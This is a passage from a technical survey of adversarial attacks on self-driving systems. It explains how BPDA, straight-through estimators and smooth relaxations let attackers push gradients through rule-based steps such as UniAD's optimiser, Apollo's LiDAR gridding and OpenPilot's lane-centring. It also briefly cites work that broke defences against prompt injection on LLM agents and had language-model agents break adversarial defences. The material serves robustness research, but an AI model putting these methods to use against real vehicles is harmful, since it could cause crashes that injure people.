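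Intermittent errors are enough to make some systems fail. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks in the CARLA simulator on end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into driving decisions. Perturbing only intermittent frames degraded the driving significantly. *AD²* also notes that attack research still rarely uses closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what its camera records next.

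### UniAD and its collision optimiser

Several end-to-end driving models still end with a rule-based step, even though one network replaces most of the pipeline. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the best known example, UniAD, whose learned modules track road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas of ground will be occupied. The modules exchange lists of numbers called queries instead of discrete objects, and the tracker avoids non-differentiable post-processing, so a gradient can pass from the planned path back to the camera images.

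UniAD's planning network returns six points half a second apart, according to *LaWanle* (2026), a study of how driving models handle turns. When the model is in use, a rule-based collision optimiser then moves the points away from areas that UniAD predicts will be occupied, which makes UniAD a hybrid system.

In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the stop-sign researchers, left the optimiser out of their search. They added noise to the camera images and to the queries passed between modules, and updated all the noise together over ten PGD-like steps. They added none to the occupancy map because it is used only by the optimiser, which they describe as non-differentiable.

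On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the attack raised the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path from 1.09 to 5.37 metres, and the share of plans that hit something from 0.32% to 4.33%. An attack that changed only the images raised them to 2.90 metres and 2.27%. The stronger attack needs an intruder who can alter data inside the car's computer, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be more effective with the same access.

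Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they scored the plan before or after the optimiser had moved it. *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models* (2025) lists the published results as 1.03 metres and 0.31%. Their own results without an attack are close to these, but that doesn't show which plan they scored. Either way, the attack reached the optimiser indirectly. Its loss rewarded errors in the occupancy forecast, and the overlap between predicted and true occupancy near the car fell from 64.0% to 17.6%. With a forecast that poor, an optimiser could miss real obstacles or steer around imaginary ones.

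*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) attacked UniAD in a closed-loop test, using adversarial traffic instead of altered pixels. In one example, UniAD planned a turn to avoid an adversarial vehicle, but the car still collided with it. The study used UniAD's official code, but that doesn't establish whether the optimiser was on, because researchers run the model both with and without it.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024), a simulator that renders realistic camera images and stages imminent collisions, shows how much the setting matters. The optimiser prevented many crashes with stationary objects but few other crashes. *CriticalScenes* (2026) ran an unmodified UniAD on the same benchmark, and its results indicate which setting it probably used.

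| Staged collision | UniAD without optimiser, *NeuroNCAP* | UniAD with optimiser, *NeuroNCAP* | UniAD in *CriticalScenes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 87.8% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| Frontal | 98.4% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Side | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| All | 88.6% | 68.7% | 66.7% |

All four results from *CriticalScenes* are within about two percentage points of the figures with the optimiser on, so it was almost certainly on. Readers can make the same comparison for an attack study that omits the setting, if it reports attack-free collision rates on this benchmark. It is better for a study to state the setting, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does. That paper, which predicts UniAD's collisions, specifies that the optimiser was running but that the collision labels came from the plan before optimisation.

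Even with the setting known, a tester who left the optimiser out can't assume it would have made the plans safer. *SparseDrive* (2024) re-implemented the collision measure used on recorded drives and found that the optimiser made planning more dangerous. Collisions are rare on such drives, so the optimiser has few to prevent and many chances to disturb a good plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) observed that optimised paths cross the edge of the road more often, because the optimiser doesn't use the map.

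*LaWanle* measured this side effect. When the optimiser moved a point by more than a metre, it took the plan off the drivable area 4.6% of the time and brought it back 0.6% of the time. An attacker could try to exploit this by making UniAD predict an obstacle that doesn't exist, so that the optimiser pushes the path off the road. Nothing guides a search that leaves out the optimiser toward such an attack, since the network's own path may be good.

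Whether a perception error leads to a crash can depend on the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) gave a textbook path planner the same perception output as UniAD's own planner. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. It also failed in some runs where UniAD's planner had succeeded, for example when it was slower to pass a car that then turned towards it. An attack on UniAD's perception could therefore have different consequences for each planner.

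Some end-to-end models have no such rules to leave out. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks three networks that output steering and acceleration directly. Despite the similar name, UniAD is not one of them. A single faint perturbation, reused across the frames of a recorded drive, changed the steering by an average of 29.2° for one network and 3.54° for another. These are also component-level results, because the recording doesn't react to the steering. In a real car, the changed steering would alter the next images, and the same perturbation might have more or less effect.

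### Tests on small self-driving cars

Small robot cars let researchers observe the remaining steps on real hardware. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) cite the stop-sign study as a main reason for their experiments. They used two research cars, the JetRacer and the Yahboom ROSMaster X3, which followed a road at 1 to 2 metres per second.

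A ResNet-18 network on each car predicts a target point on the road from the lower half of the camera image. Ordinary code limits the prediction to a valid range and converts it into steering and speed commands. The motor software then enforces safety bounds and limits how fast the commands can change. These limits can reduce the effect of a network error before it reaches the wheels. The motors also accept a new command only every 50 milliseconds, while the camera takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so at most two in three predictions can lead to a command.

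Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared five classes of attack:

- the fast gradient sign method
- PGD
- interception of data between modules
- delays and dropped frames
- false lane lines from a projector

They recorded the deviation in steering, the processing time and the frame rate.

The gradient-based attacks added their perturbations to the network's input, after code had cropped and rescaled the image. The search therefore left out rules on both sides of the network, but the rules after it still ran when the car drove. PGD changed the steering substantially, often making it oscillate rapidly. Left and right errors can partly cancel out, so a large average deviation may move the car less than a small constant one.

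PGD also slowed the car's software, because each attack step ran on the same small computer that drove the car. A delay alone can cause bad steering, so it is hard to tell how much of the deviation came from the perturbation. Running the same computation and then discarding the perturbation would separate the two effects. Intercepting commands after the network and projecting lane lines both produced large deviations with little extra computation.

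These experiments trace an error further than a test of the network alone would, but the outcome they measure is still a change in steering. To count system-level success, a tester would have to record whether the car left its lane or hit something within the eight seconds.

### When to leave the step out

Leaving out a rule is a sound choice if the rule has no memory and responds in one direction, as a single threshold on a score does. A tester can check for this before computing any gradients by feeding the rule a series of increasingly bad component outputs. In the toy system with the extra rule, trying a handful of scores shows that every score following a frame at 0.82 makes the car brake. If an attack makes the complete system do the harmful thing within the perturbation budget, it is sound evidence however the tester found the input.

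The method understates the danger when harm depends on something the component's loss ignores, such as the timing of errors across frames, the distance at which they occur, or a second input to the rule, like UniAD's occupancy forecast. The choice of loss can also lead a tester to underestimate the danger even when the system is split in the right place, as the near-zero alignment that Bouzidi and colleagues measured between planning error and collisions suggests. One remedy is to aim the loss at the planner's final choice. Until a tester has tried attacks designed around the omitted rules, an attack's failure on the complete system is weak evidence of robustness.

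The method overstates the danger when a tester reports component errors without the final run, or switches off a protective rule during that run. With stationary objects, leaving out UniAD's optimiser would raise the collision rate from about 35% to 88% even without an attack. Some commercial cars appear to remember a sign after detecting it once, which could make a high miss rate matter even less. In the original RP₂ attack at 25 miles per hour, the 71.2% miss rate exaggerated the threat from the printed pattern, which caused no violations. The absence of violations, however, hid how vulnerable the car was to a pattern optimised for the right stretch of road.

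## Approximating the step on the backward pass only

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) suits rules that run before the network, which are hard to leave out. The attacker runs the real code on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 to attack defences that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Most of the evidence about BPDA still comes from such defences, not from cars or robots.

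### The straight-through estimator

A defence of this kind computes f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f classifies the result. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇f(g(x)) · g′(x)

where ∇f(g(x)) is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image. If g compresses the image as a JPEG file, it rounds many numbers, so g′(x) is zero almost everywhere and so is the product.

But the classifier still has to recognise ordinary images after cleaning, so g usually changes them only a little, and g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a derivative of 1. Replacing g′(x) with 1 leaves ∇f(g(x)). The attacker cleans the image with the real code, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the original. This is the straight-through estimator, which researchers already used to train networks.

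The argument has a gap, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative ranges from −9 to 11. This is less of a problem for rounding, whose graph is a staircase with an average slope of 1. The identity's slope matches that average, even though it is wrong at almost every point.

### The general method

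BPDA extends the idea to any non-differentiable step for which the attacker can find a similar differentiable function:

1. Run the whole system on the current input, with the real code for every step.
2. Compute the gradient backwards from the loss. Use the ordinary derivative of each differentiable step, and the substitute's derivative for each non-differentiable one.
3. Change the input as PGD would, and pull it back inside the perturbation budget.
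4. Return to line 1 until the real system does the harmful thing or the loss stops improving.

BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because the approximate gradient makes each update slightly wrong. It is easy to implement. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a wrapper that takes the real step and any substitute function, and one line of code selects the identity as the substitute.

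Suppose code in the toy system rounds both readings to one decimal place before the detector computes s = sigmoid(2·x₁ − x₂). The rounding and the braking threshold both have zero derivatives, so the attacker treats each as the identity on the backward pass. The attacker takes five steps of 0.12, which together use the full budget of 0.6.

| Step | Input | After rounding | Score | Does the car brake? |
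|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.50) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.82 | Yes |
| 1 | (0.88, 0.62) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.77 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.74) | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.71 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.64, 0.86) | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.57 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.52, 0.98) | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | (0.40, 1.10) | (0.4, 1.1) | 0.43 | No |

Coarser rounding shows why the forward pass should stay exact. If the code rounds to the nearest 0.25, the input (0.4, 1.1) becomes (0.5, 1.0), so the score is exactly 0.5 and the car brakes. An attacker who replaced the rounding with the identity on both passes would compute a score of 0.43 and report a success that the real car doesn't reproduce. No input within a budget of 0.6 stops this car from braking, so the rounding does protect it here, but only by a small margin. At a budget of 0.63, both readings can round to the next value and the score falls to 0.32.

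Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative network. This approach was also many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Eight were presented as robust to white-box attacks, and the ninth was proposed only as a way to detect adversarial examples. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models the defences' inventors had set.

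BPDA was used against four of the seven defences. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws, defeated defences that used random numbers. Some defences had to be attacked with both methods. The table gives the accuracy under attack for six of the nine defences.

| Defence | Test images | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | BPDA | 0% |
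| Compression, quilting and other image transformations | ImageNet (larger photographs) | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The attacks partially succeeded against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network.

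Thermometer encoding shows how much an evaluation can depend on the gradient. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six levels. The identity can't replace this step, because the step turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues instead used min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1) for level k on the backward pass, which has a slope of 1 for every level the pixel exceeds. The defence's inventors had designed their own attack on the encoded values, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

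When the inventors added adversarial training to the encoding, the network kept 80% accuracy under their own attack but only 30% under BPDA. The 30% is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. The inventors had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### What adaptive evaluation has found since

The case study changed how researchers test defences, but many of the new tests were still too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had faced such tests, and circumvented every one.

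Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences they studied. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. This mistake is easy to make with BPDA, because libraries provide it ready-made and the identity always looks like a reasonable first choice of substitute. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence where possible, including its preprocessing, and adding complexity only when a simpler attack fails. They also warn that when the loss doesn't track the attack's success, even a perfect optimiser can fail, so a better substitute derivative wouldn't help.

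They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim by asking language models to break published defences without help. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

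Defences outside image classification have done no better. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) examined eight defences meant to protect language-model agents from instructions hidden in the data they read, and broke each with attacks designed for it.

### Steps that don't resemble the identity

A cleaned image looks like the original, but most rule-based modules return something very different from their input. A planner turns obstacles into a path, a tracker turns boxes from one frame into objects with identities and speeds, and Apollo's gridding code turns coordinates into counts. In all three cases the input and output have different numbers of entries, so the attacker has to work out which input should affect which output, and in which direction.

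The identity can match a step's input and output formats and still give the wrong gradient direction. For example, a car might use g(x) = 1 − round(x) to turn a network's confidence x that the road is clear, between 0 and 1, into an obstacle flag. At x = 0.4, the flag is 1 and the car brakes. The attacker wants the flag to be 0 and may change x by 0.2.

The identity has a slope of +1, so the attacker lowers x to try to lower the flag. The input stops at 0.2, the edge of the budget, and the flag stays at 1 no matter how many more iterations the attacker runs. The right substitute, 1 − x, has a slope of −1, so the attacker raises x to 0.6 and the flag drops to 0. The first attack would make the system look robust, although a harmful input was just as close in the other direction.

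A rule's output often rises with some inputs and falls with others. Time to collision, for example, rises with the gap to the car ahead and falls with the closing speed, so a substitute that gives both inputs the same sign is wrong about one of them. A tester can catch this error by varying one input at a time across its range and checking whether the output moves in the direction the substitute predicts.

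A network trained to imitate the step can produce a weaker attack than the crude identity approximation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-tested BaRT, a defence that applies a series of random image transformations. BPDA with trained networks was weaker than an attack that treated every transformation as the identity. Some transformations were hard to imitate, and training may have settled on poor solutions. The networks had also been trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images already altered by earlier transformations. The same mismatch could arise in any pipeline with several rules in a row, so a tester should train each substitute on the inputs its step receives.

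### Defences built to defeat BPDA

If BPDA relies on g(x) ≈ x, a defender might try to make g(x) very different from x. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) say such a function should preserve the classifier's answers, change the image a great deal, behave randomly and be non-differentiable.

Their main design first applies feature distillation, a variant of JPEG compression, as the non-differentiable step. It then randomly distorts the image, stretching and squeezing it in a grid pattern and dropping some pixels. They tested the design on 100 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label. BPDA combined with EOT succeeded 7% of the time.

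The 7% figure makes the defence look stronger than it was, because the same attack reduced accuracy from 95% to 58%. Misclassifying a stop sign may be dangerous for a car whichever wrong label the classifier chooses.

Qiu and colleagues also broke the defence themselves. They left feature distillation out when computing the gradient, averaged over the random distortion, and tested each candidate on the full system in every round. The attack reached 40% success after 50 rounds and 90% after 10,000, which took just under 20 hours. They considered this too slow to be practical. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence more robust, and for a fixed target such as a road sign, 20 hours of computing is a minor obstacle.

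Applying feature distillation three times kept this attack below 50% success after 10,000 rounds, but the attack still had no gradient for that step. A better-suited attack would run the compression on the forward pass, use a smooth version of it on the backward pass, and take the exact derivative of the distortion. When g(x) ≈ x doesn't hold, the identity is ruled out as a substitute, but other functions may still work.

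Nobody appears to have published an attack on the exact combination since. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested one half of it, feature distillation, on its own against a black-box attacker who could query the defended system. On pictures of clothing, the defended classifier generally did worse than one with no defence. On CIFAR-10 it did about the same or worse, except in one setting where it gained 13.8 percentage points.

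*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) describes an earlier defence that runs a PGD-like attack on a second network and feeds the resulting noisy image to the classifier. Each iteration contains non-differentiable steps, all of which BPDA has to approximate. BPDA found adversarial examples when the defence used two iterations or fewer, but hardly any when it used more than four. Xiao and Zheng attribute this to errors that accumulate from one iteration to the next. They were testing their own defence, so a more determined attacker might do better, but the same difficulty applies to a planner that repeats a rule many times.

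### Diffusion-based cleaning

Defences now often clean images with a diffusion model, called a purifier, which adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then removes the noise over many network runs. Each run is usually differentiable, but computing the gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory. For one 2 GB model, five denoising steps needed up to 25 GB, according to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025).

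Evaluators therefore often fall back on BPDA. *NADD* (2026) reports results for both BPDA and a PGD attack with EOT. White-box tests of other purifiers, such as *PurSAMERE* (2026), also use BPDA.

The identity can be a poor substitute for the purifier on the backward pass, even though a purified photograph closely resembles the original. The purifier is designed to keep the picture and remove small changes to it, which are what the attacker needs to control. Even when its output is close to x, its derivative can be far from the identity's.

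In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured how much this approximation weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they compared BPDA with attacks that computed gradients directly through the defence, or through a shortened version of it when memory ran out. The defences included ADP, DiffPure and GDMP, which are diffusion-based or closely related, and DISCO, which uses another kind of network to restore the image.

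| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

BPDA overstated the accuracy of these defences by 33 to 52 percentage points. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the shortened version misses part of the full gradient, so the attack that produced the lower figure for DiffPure was incomplete and the true gap may be wider.

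Approximations that sound more rigorous can mislead too. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards with little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the result depends on the numerical solver. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when attacked this way, much closer to the BPDA figure than to the 46.8%. Another defence, SODEF, appeared to improve an existing classifier's accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8% when Lee and Kim used the adjoint method. With direct gradients, accuracy fell to 49.3%, below that of the classifier without SODEF.

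Computing gradients through the whole purifier has since become more practical. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes them one segment at a time, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses gradient checkpointing with EOT. *Keep It Real* tried a BPDA attack with a trained network as the substitute, which did no better than random noise. It also ran PGD with gradients through the whole of a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps, which cut that purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1% and took two days on two data-centre graphics cards. The two results aren't directly comparable because the second purifier was easier to attack, but the first shows that a BPDA attack may fail only because its substitute is bad.

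Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, likewise rate identity BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Their own attack follows gradients through a purifier with only three denoising steps and averages over the purifier's randomness. They tested the resulting images unchanged on filtering, compression and diffusion defences that the attack had never queried. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems shared one undefended classifier, which the attacker knew, so the figure doesn't apply to a system whose classifier is also secret.

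This attack uses its short purifier on both passes, although Athalye and colleagues had found that using a substitute on both passes works badly. The results differ because a short diffusion purifier, unlike the identity, reacts to small changes much as a long one does. Using the exact step on the forward pass can't correct for a substitute with the wrong slope.

### Thresholded patch detectors

Thresholds are a better match for the straight-through estimator. Some defences look for adversarial patches and blank them out before the image reaches the main network. A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and code thresholds these probabilities to produce a binary mask. Raising a pixel's probability can only switch its mask value from off to on, so the estimator's slope of 1 has the right sign.

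*Segment and Complete* (2021) defends object detectors in this way. It thresholds the probabilities at 0.5, applies a shape-completion algorithm with two more thresholds, and combines the masks for patches of several sizes by thresholding their sum. The paper attacks this defense with a straight-through estimator at every threshold. Because the gradient might spread over every patch that could cover a pixel, instead of concentrating on those that caused it to be masked, the paper also tests an attack that combines the masks more smoothly. The plain straight-through version is still the strongest adaptive attack in the paper.

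*RADAP* (2023) reports such an attack in face recognition. The segmentation network found the patches and the defence worked when the attacker considered only the recognition network. But when the attacker also used BPDA to pass a gradient through the mask, the attack exposed what the paper calls a critical vulnerability in a defence that relies on the segmentation network alone.

We can't measure how far these attacks fall short of exact gradients, because the exact gradient of a threshold is zero. A gradient-free attack is the better comparison. If it finds harmful inputs that BPDA missed, the substitute caused the failure.

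BPDA rarely overstates an attack's success on a deterministic system, because each input is tested on the real code. The risk is greater with random systems. A diffusion purifier sometimes causes an error on an image that it usually handles correctly, so an attacker who tries hundreds of inputs and keeps any that worked once will collect some of these accidents. To avoid this when attacking the random resizing defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an image as adversarial only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

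## Replacing the rules with a smooth or learned copy

A tester can also build a differentiable copy of a rule-based module and attack the copy. The tester can write a smooth relaxation of a simple rule by hand, or train a surrogate to imitate one that is long, complicated or hidden. Unlike BPDA, both methods use the copy on the forward pass too, so the search can run without the original system, which may be slow or expensive. However, the search may end on an input that fools only the copy.

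### Smoothing a threshold

In the toy system, the car brakes if the detector's score s is at least 0.5. A sigmoid gives a smooth version of this rule:

b = sigmoid(k·(s − 0.5))

The braking signal b runs from 0 to 1, and k sets how sharply it rises around the threshold. The slope of b with respect to s is k·b·(1 − b). The table gives this slope at the starting score of 0.82 and at 0.57, close to the threshold.

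| k | b at s = 0.82 | Slope at s = 0.82 | Slope at s = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 2.22 |
| 100 | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.09 |

The real rule outputs 1 at both scores, so k = 100 gives the closest copy, but it also gives the weakest signal where the attack starts.

In principle, PGD can still follow a slope of 10⁻¹², but software usually computes the slope from b·(1 − b). At s = 0.82, 32-bit arithmetic rounds b to exactly 1 once k exceeds about 55, so the computed slope is zero, as it was for the ballot classifiers.

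The usual remedy is to start with a small k and raise it during the search. The small k brings the score near the threshold, where a larger k also gives a usable slope.

In the toy system, k affects only the gradient, because b falls below 0.5 exactly when s does. k matters more if later code uses b. Suppose the braking force is proportional to b. At s = 0.57 with k = 5, the copy brakes with 59% of full force, while the real car brakes fully. A simulation built on the copy could then show a crash that the real car would avoid.

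### Smoothing a choice

Suppose a planner has to pass an obstacle straight ahead. It can swerve 2 metres left, which scores 2.0, or 2 metres right, which scores 1.5, and it picks the option with the higher score. The softmax function replaces this choice with a weighted average of the two options. Each option gets a weight proportional to e^(β·score), where β plays the same role as k.

At β = 1, the weights are 62% and 38%, and the average path is 0.49 metres to the left. The planner would never choose that path, which may run into the obstacle. At β = 10, the left option has 99.3% of the weight and the average is 1.97 metres to the left, close to the real decision. But the signal weakens as the copy gets closer to the real planner. For each unit of change in the gap between the two scores, the average path moves by 0.94 metres at β = 1, 0.27 metres at β = 10, and hardly at all at β = 100.

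A sharper softmax doesn't remove every error. An attacker who wants the car to hit the obstacle might reward average paths that pass close to it. The best average path is then exactly in the middle, and for every β the attacker reaches it by making the two scores equal. The search stops there with a predicted collision, but the real car still swerves 2 metres to one side.

One way to avoid this is to compute the loss for each option separately and average the losses instead of the paths. Neither swerve hits the obstacle, so the averaged loss correctly shows that changing the choice can't cause a crash.

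### Soft counting in LiDAR-Adv

Apollo's gridding code comes before the network, so a tester can't simply leave it out. LiDAR-Adv, the attack that Cao and colleagues built against Apollo 2.0, replaces this code with a relaxation. The attacker reshapes a solid object so that Apollo fails to detect it, and the gradient has to pass from the network's scores back to the object's surface. The attack computes the scores in four steps:

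1. A simulated LiDAR sends out beams in directions taken from a real road scan and computes where each one meets the object. Background points behind the object disappear, as they would in a real scan.
2. A soft version of the gridding code turns the points into column features.
3. Apollo's own network scores each cell.
4. The loss adds up the network's detection confidence over the area that the object covers. A penalty discourages large or jagged changes to the shape.

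The attack uses a smooth approximation of the rule-based code before the network and leaves out the clustering and tracking code after it.

The relaxation changes the second step, in which Apollo assigns each laser point to exactly one cell. In one dimension, suppose two neighbouring cells have centres at 2 and 3. A point at 2.3 adds 1 to the first cell's count and 0 to the second's, and moving it to 2.4 changes neither count. The soft version shares the point between the cells according to distance. At 2.3 it adds 0.7 and 0.3, and at 2.4 it adds 0.6 and 0.4, so the counts now have a nonzero slope.

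In three dimensions, each point is shared among the eight cells whose centres surround it. The weight for each cell is

(1 − d₁)·(1 − d₂)·(1 − d₃)

where the three distances run along the three axes in units of one cell. The eight weights add up to 1, so every point still counts once. This scheme is called trilinear weighting.

The soft counts also supply the height features. The mean height of a column is the average height of its layers, weighted by their soft counts. Finding the greatest height requires a yes-or-no test of whether each layer contains any points. For this test, Cao and colleagues kept the real step on the forward pass and used the identity on the backward pass, as in BPDA.

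Apollo's network is designed for whole-number counts, and its scores changed when it received fractions such as 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. As a result, objects that fooled the copy were less likely to fool the real code.

Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the straight-line weights with a steeper curve, 0.5 − 0.5·tanh(20z), where z is how far the point lies beyond the cell's boundary. This is a decreasing sigmoid with k = 40. A point one tenth of a cell inside the boundary now has a weight of 0.98, much closer to the real count of 1. But in the middle of a cell, the slope is only about 10⁻⁷.

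A further version mixes an even steeper tanh with a straight line, in a proportion α set by hand. The tanh keeps the counts accurate, and the line keeps some slope everywhere. Cao and colleagues show the improvement from the tanh curve in images of the remaining error but don't quantify it.

They tested the finished objects on Apollo's perception module at 45 combinations of position and orientation. An object 50 cm across escaped detection in 32 of them (71%), and one 75 cm across in 23 (51%). With a gradient-free search using the same loss, the 50 cm object escaped in 28 and the 75 cm object in 16. These differences could be due to chance, so the main advantage of the relaxation may be the smoother shapes it produced.

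The relaxation also worked with a loss that rewarded a chosen wrong label, such as "pedestrian". This attack succeeded for 75% of the combinations of starting shape and target label.

In a road test, a car with a LiDAR drove past a 3D-printed object. Apollo detected the object in none of the 36 frames recorded near the target position. It also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, so some of the 36 misses would probably have happened without the attack. Frames from a single drive also resemble one another, which makes 36 misses weaker evidence than 36 separate trials. The attack works on one frame at a time, so it doesn't show how a car's tracker and planner would respond.

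### A smooth goal in place of the steering code

A tester may not need to relax every line of a controller. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, relaxed the attacker's goal instead. They used a patterned patch on the road surface to attack automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane.

Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot's lane-centring system. A network detects points on the lane lines, and ordinary code fits curves to them and draws a desired path midway between the curves. A controller then computes the steering angle. The researchers describe these control steps as generally not differentiable with respect to the camera image.

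Attacking a single frame would barely move the car. The car's software changes the steering by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. However large the steering error from one frame, the wheels could turn by only 1.25° before the next, which moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles per hour. The patch therefore has to work over many frames, and each frame depends on how the car steered in response to the earlier ones.

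To get a gradient, Sato and colleagues used an objective that adds up the desired path's slope ρ′ₜ(d) at every point d in every frame t. Increasing the total bends the path to the left, and decreasing it bends the path to the right. The controller is built to follow the path, so a path that bends left should make the car steer left. The objective predicts only the direction in which the steering angle should change, not the angle itself. They also wrote a differentiable version of the curve fitting, so the gradient can pass from the path back to the network and the image.

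The frames come from one ordinary recorded drive along the target road. For each version of the patch, the attack updates them in order:

1. Convert the camera frame to a view from above and draw the patch on it.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the position the car would have reached under attack, then convert it back to a camera image.
3. Run the real lane-centring software on the image to get a steering angle.
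4. Feed the angle into a simple motion model, which treats the car as a bicycle with a known wheelbase, to find its position in the next frame.

After the last frame, the attack computes the gradient for each image, averages the gradients over the patch and changes the pattern. It then simulates the drive again with the new pattern, because the gradient doesn't account for how the patch moves the car.

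Sato and colleagues evaluated 80 scenarios, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each of 40 ten-second clips. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard. That meant moving 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how strictly the researchers limited the pattern's visibility, and they took about 0.9 seconds on average.

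These success rates come from the same motion model and warped images that the search used. The tests ran the real lane-detection network and controller but simulated the car's movement and the camera's view.

In a driving simulator, the attacked car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. In a real car, the researchers injected a recorded attack into the system, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. Because the attack was injected, the real-car test measured how the car responds to bad steering decisions, but not whether its camera would pick up the pattern correctly.

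A driving simulator can be the step that needs a copy. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) looked for painted rectangles that would make a steering network go off course in CARLA. For each scenario they recorded three drives on the unpainted road, one normal and two with small steering disturbances. They then pasted the rectangles onto the recorded frames, correcting for perspective and colour.

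A rectangle's edge acts like a threshold, since most pixels are either inside or outside the rectangle. To find a slope for the width, for example, the method draws the frame slightly narrower and slightly wider and uses the difference between the two images.

This group relied on the disturbed drives to cover the positions the car might reach, whereas Sato and colleagues recomputed the frames as the car moved. The shortcut appears to have worked. In CARLA itself, the finished patterns pushed the car further off course than those from a gradient-free search, with about a tenth as many simulator runs.

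### When the controller is an optimisation problem

Some controllers need no hand-written copy because their equations already yield a derivative. Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses a series of commands by minimising a cost over the next few seconds. The cost typically penalises leaving the planned path and using too much effort, while constraints keep the commands within physical limits. The controller usually carries out the first command, then solves the problem again.

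Suppose a network requests an acceleration w, and the controller picks the acceleration u that minimises

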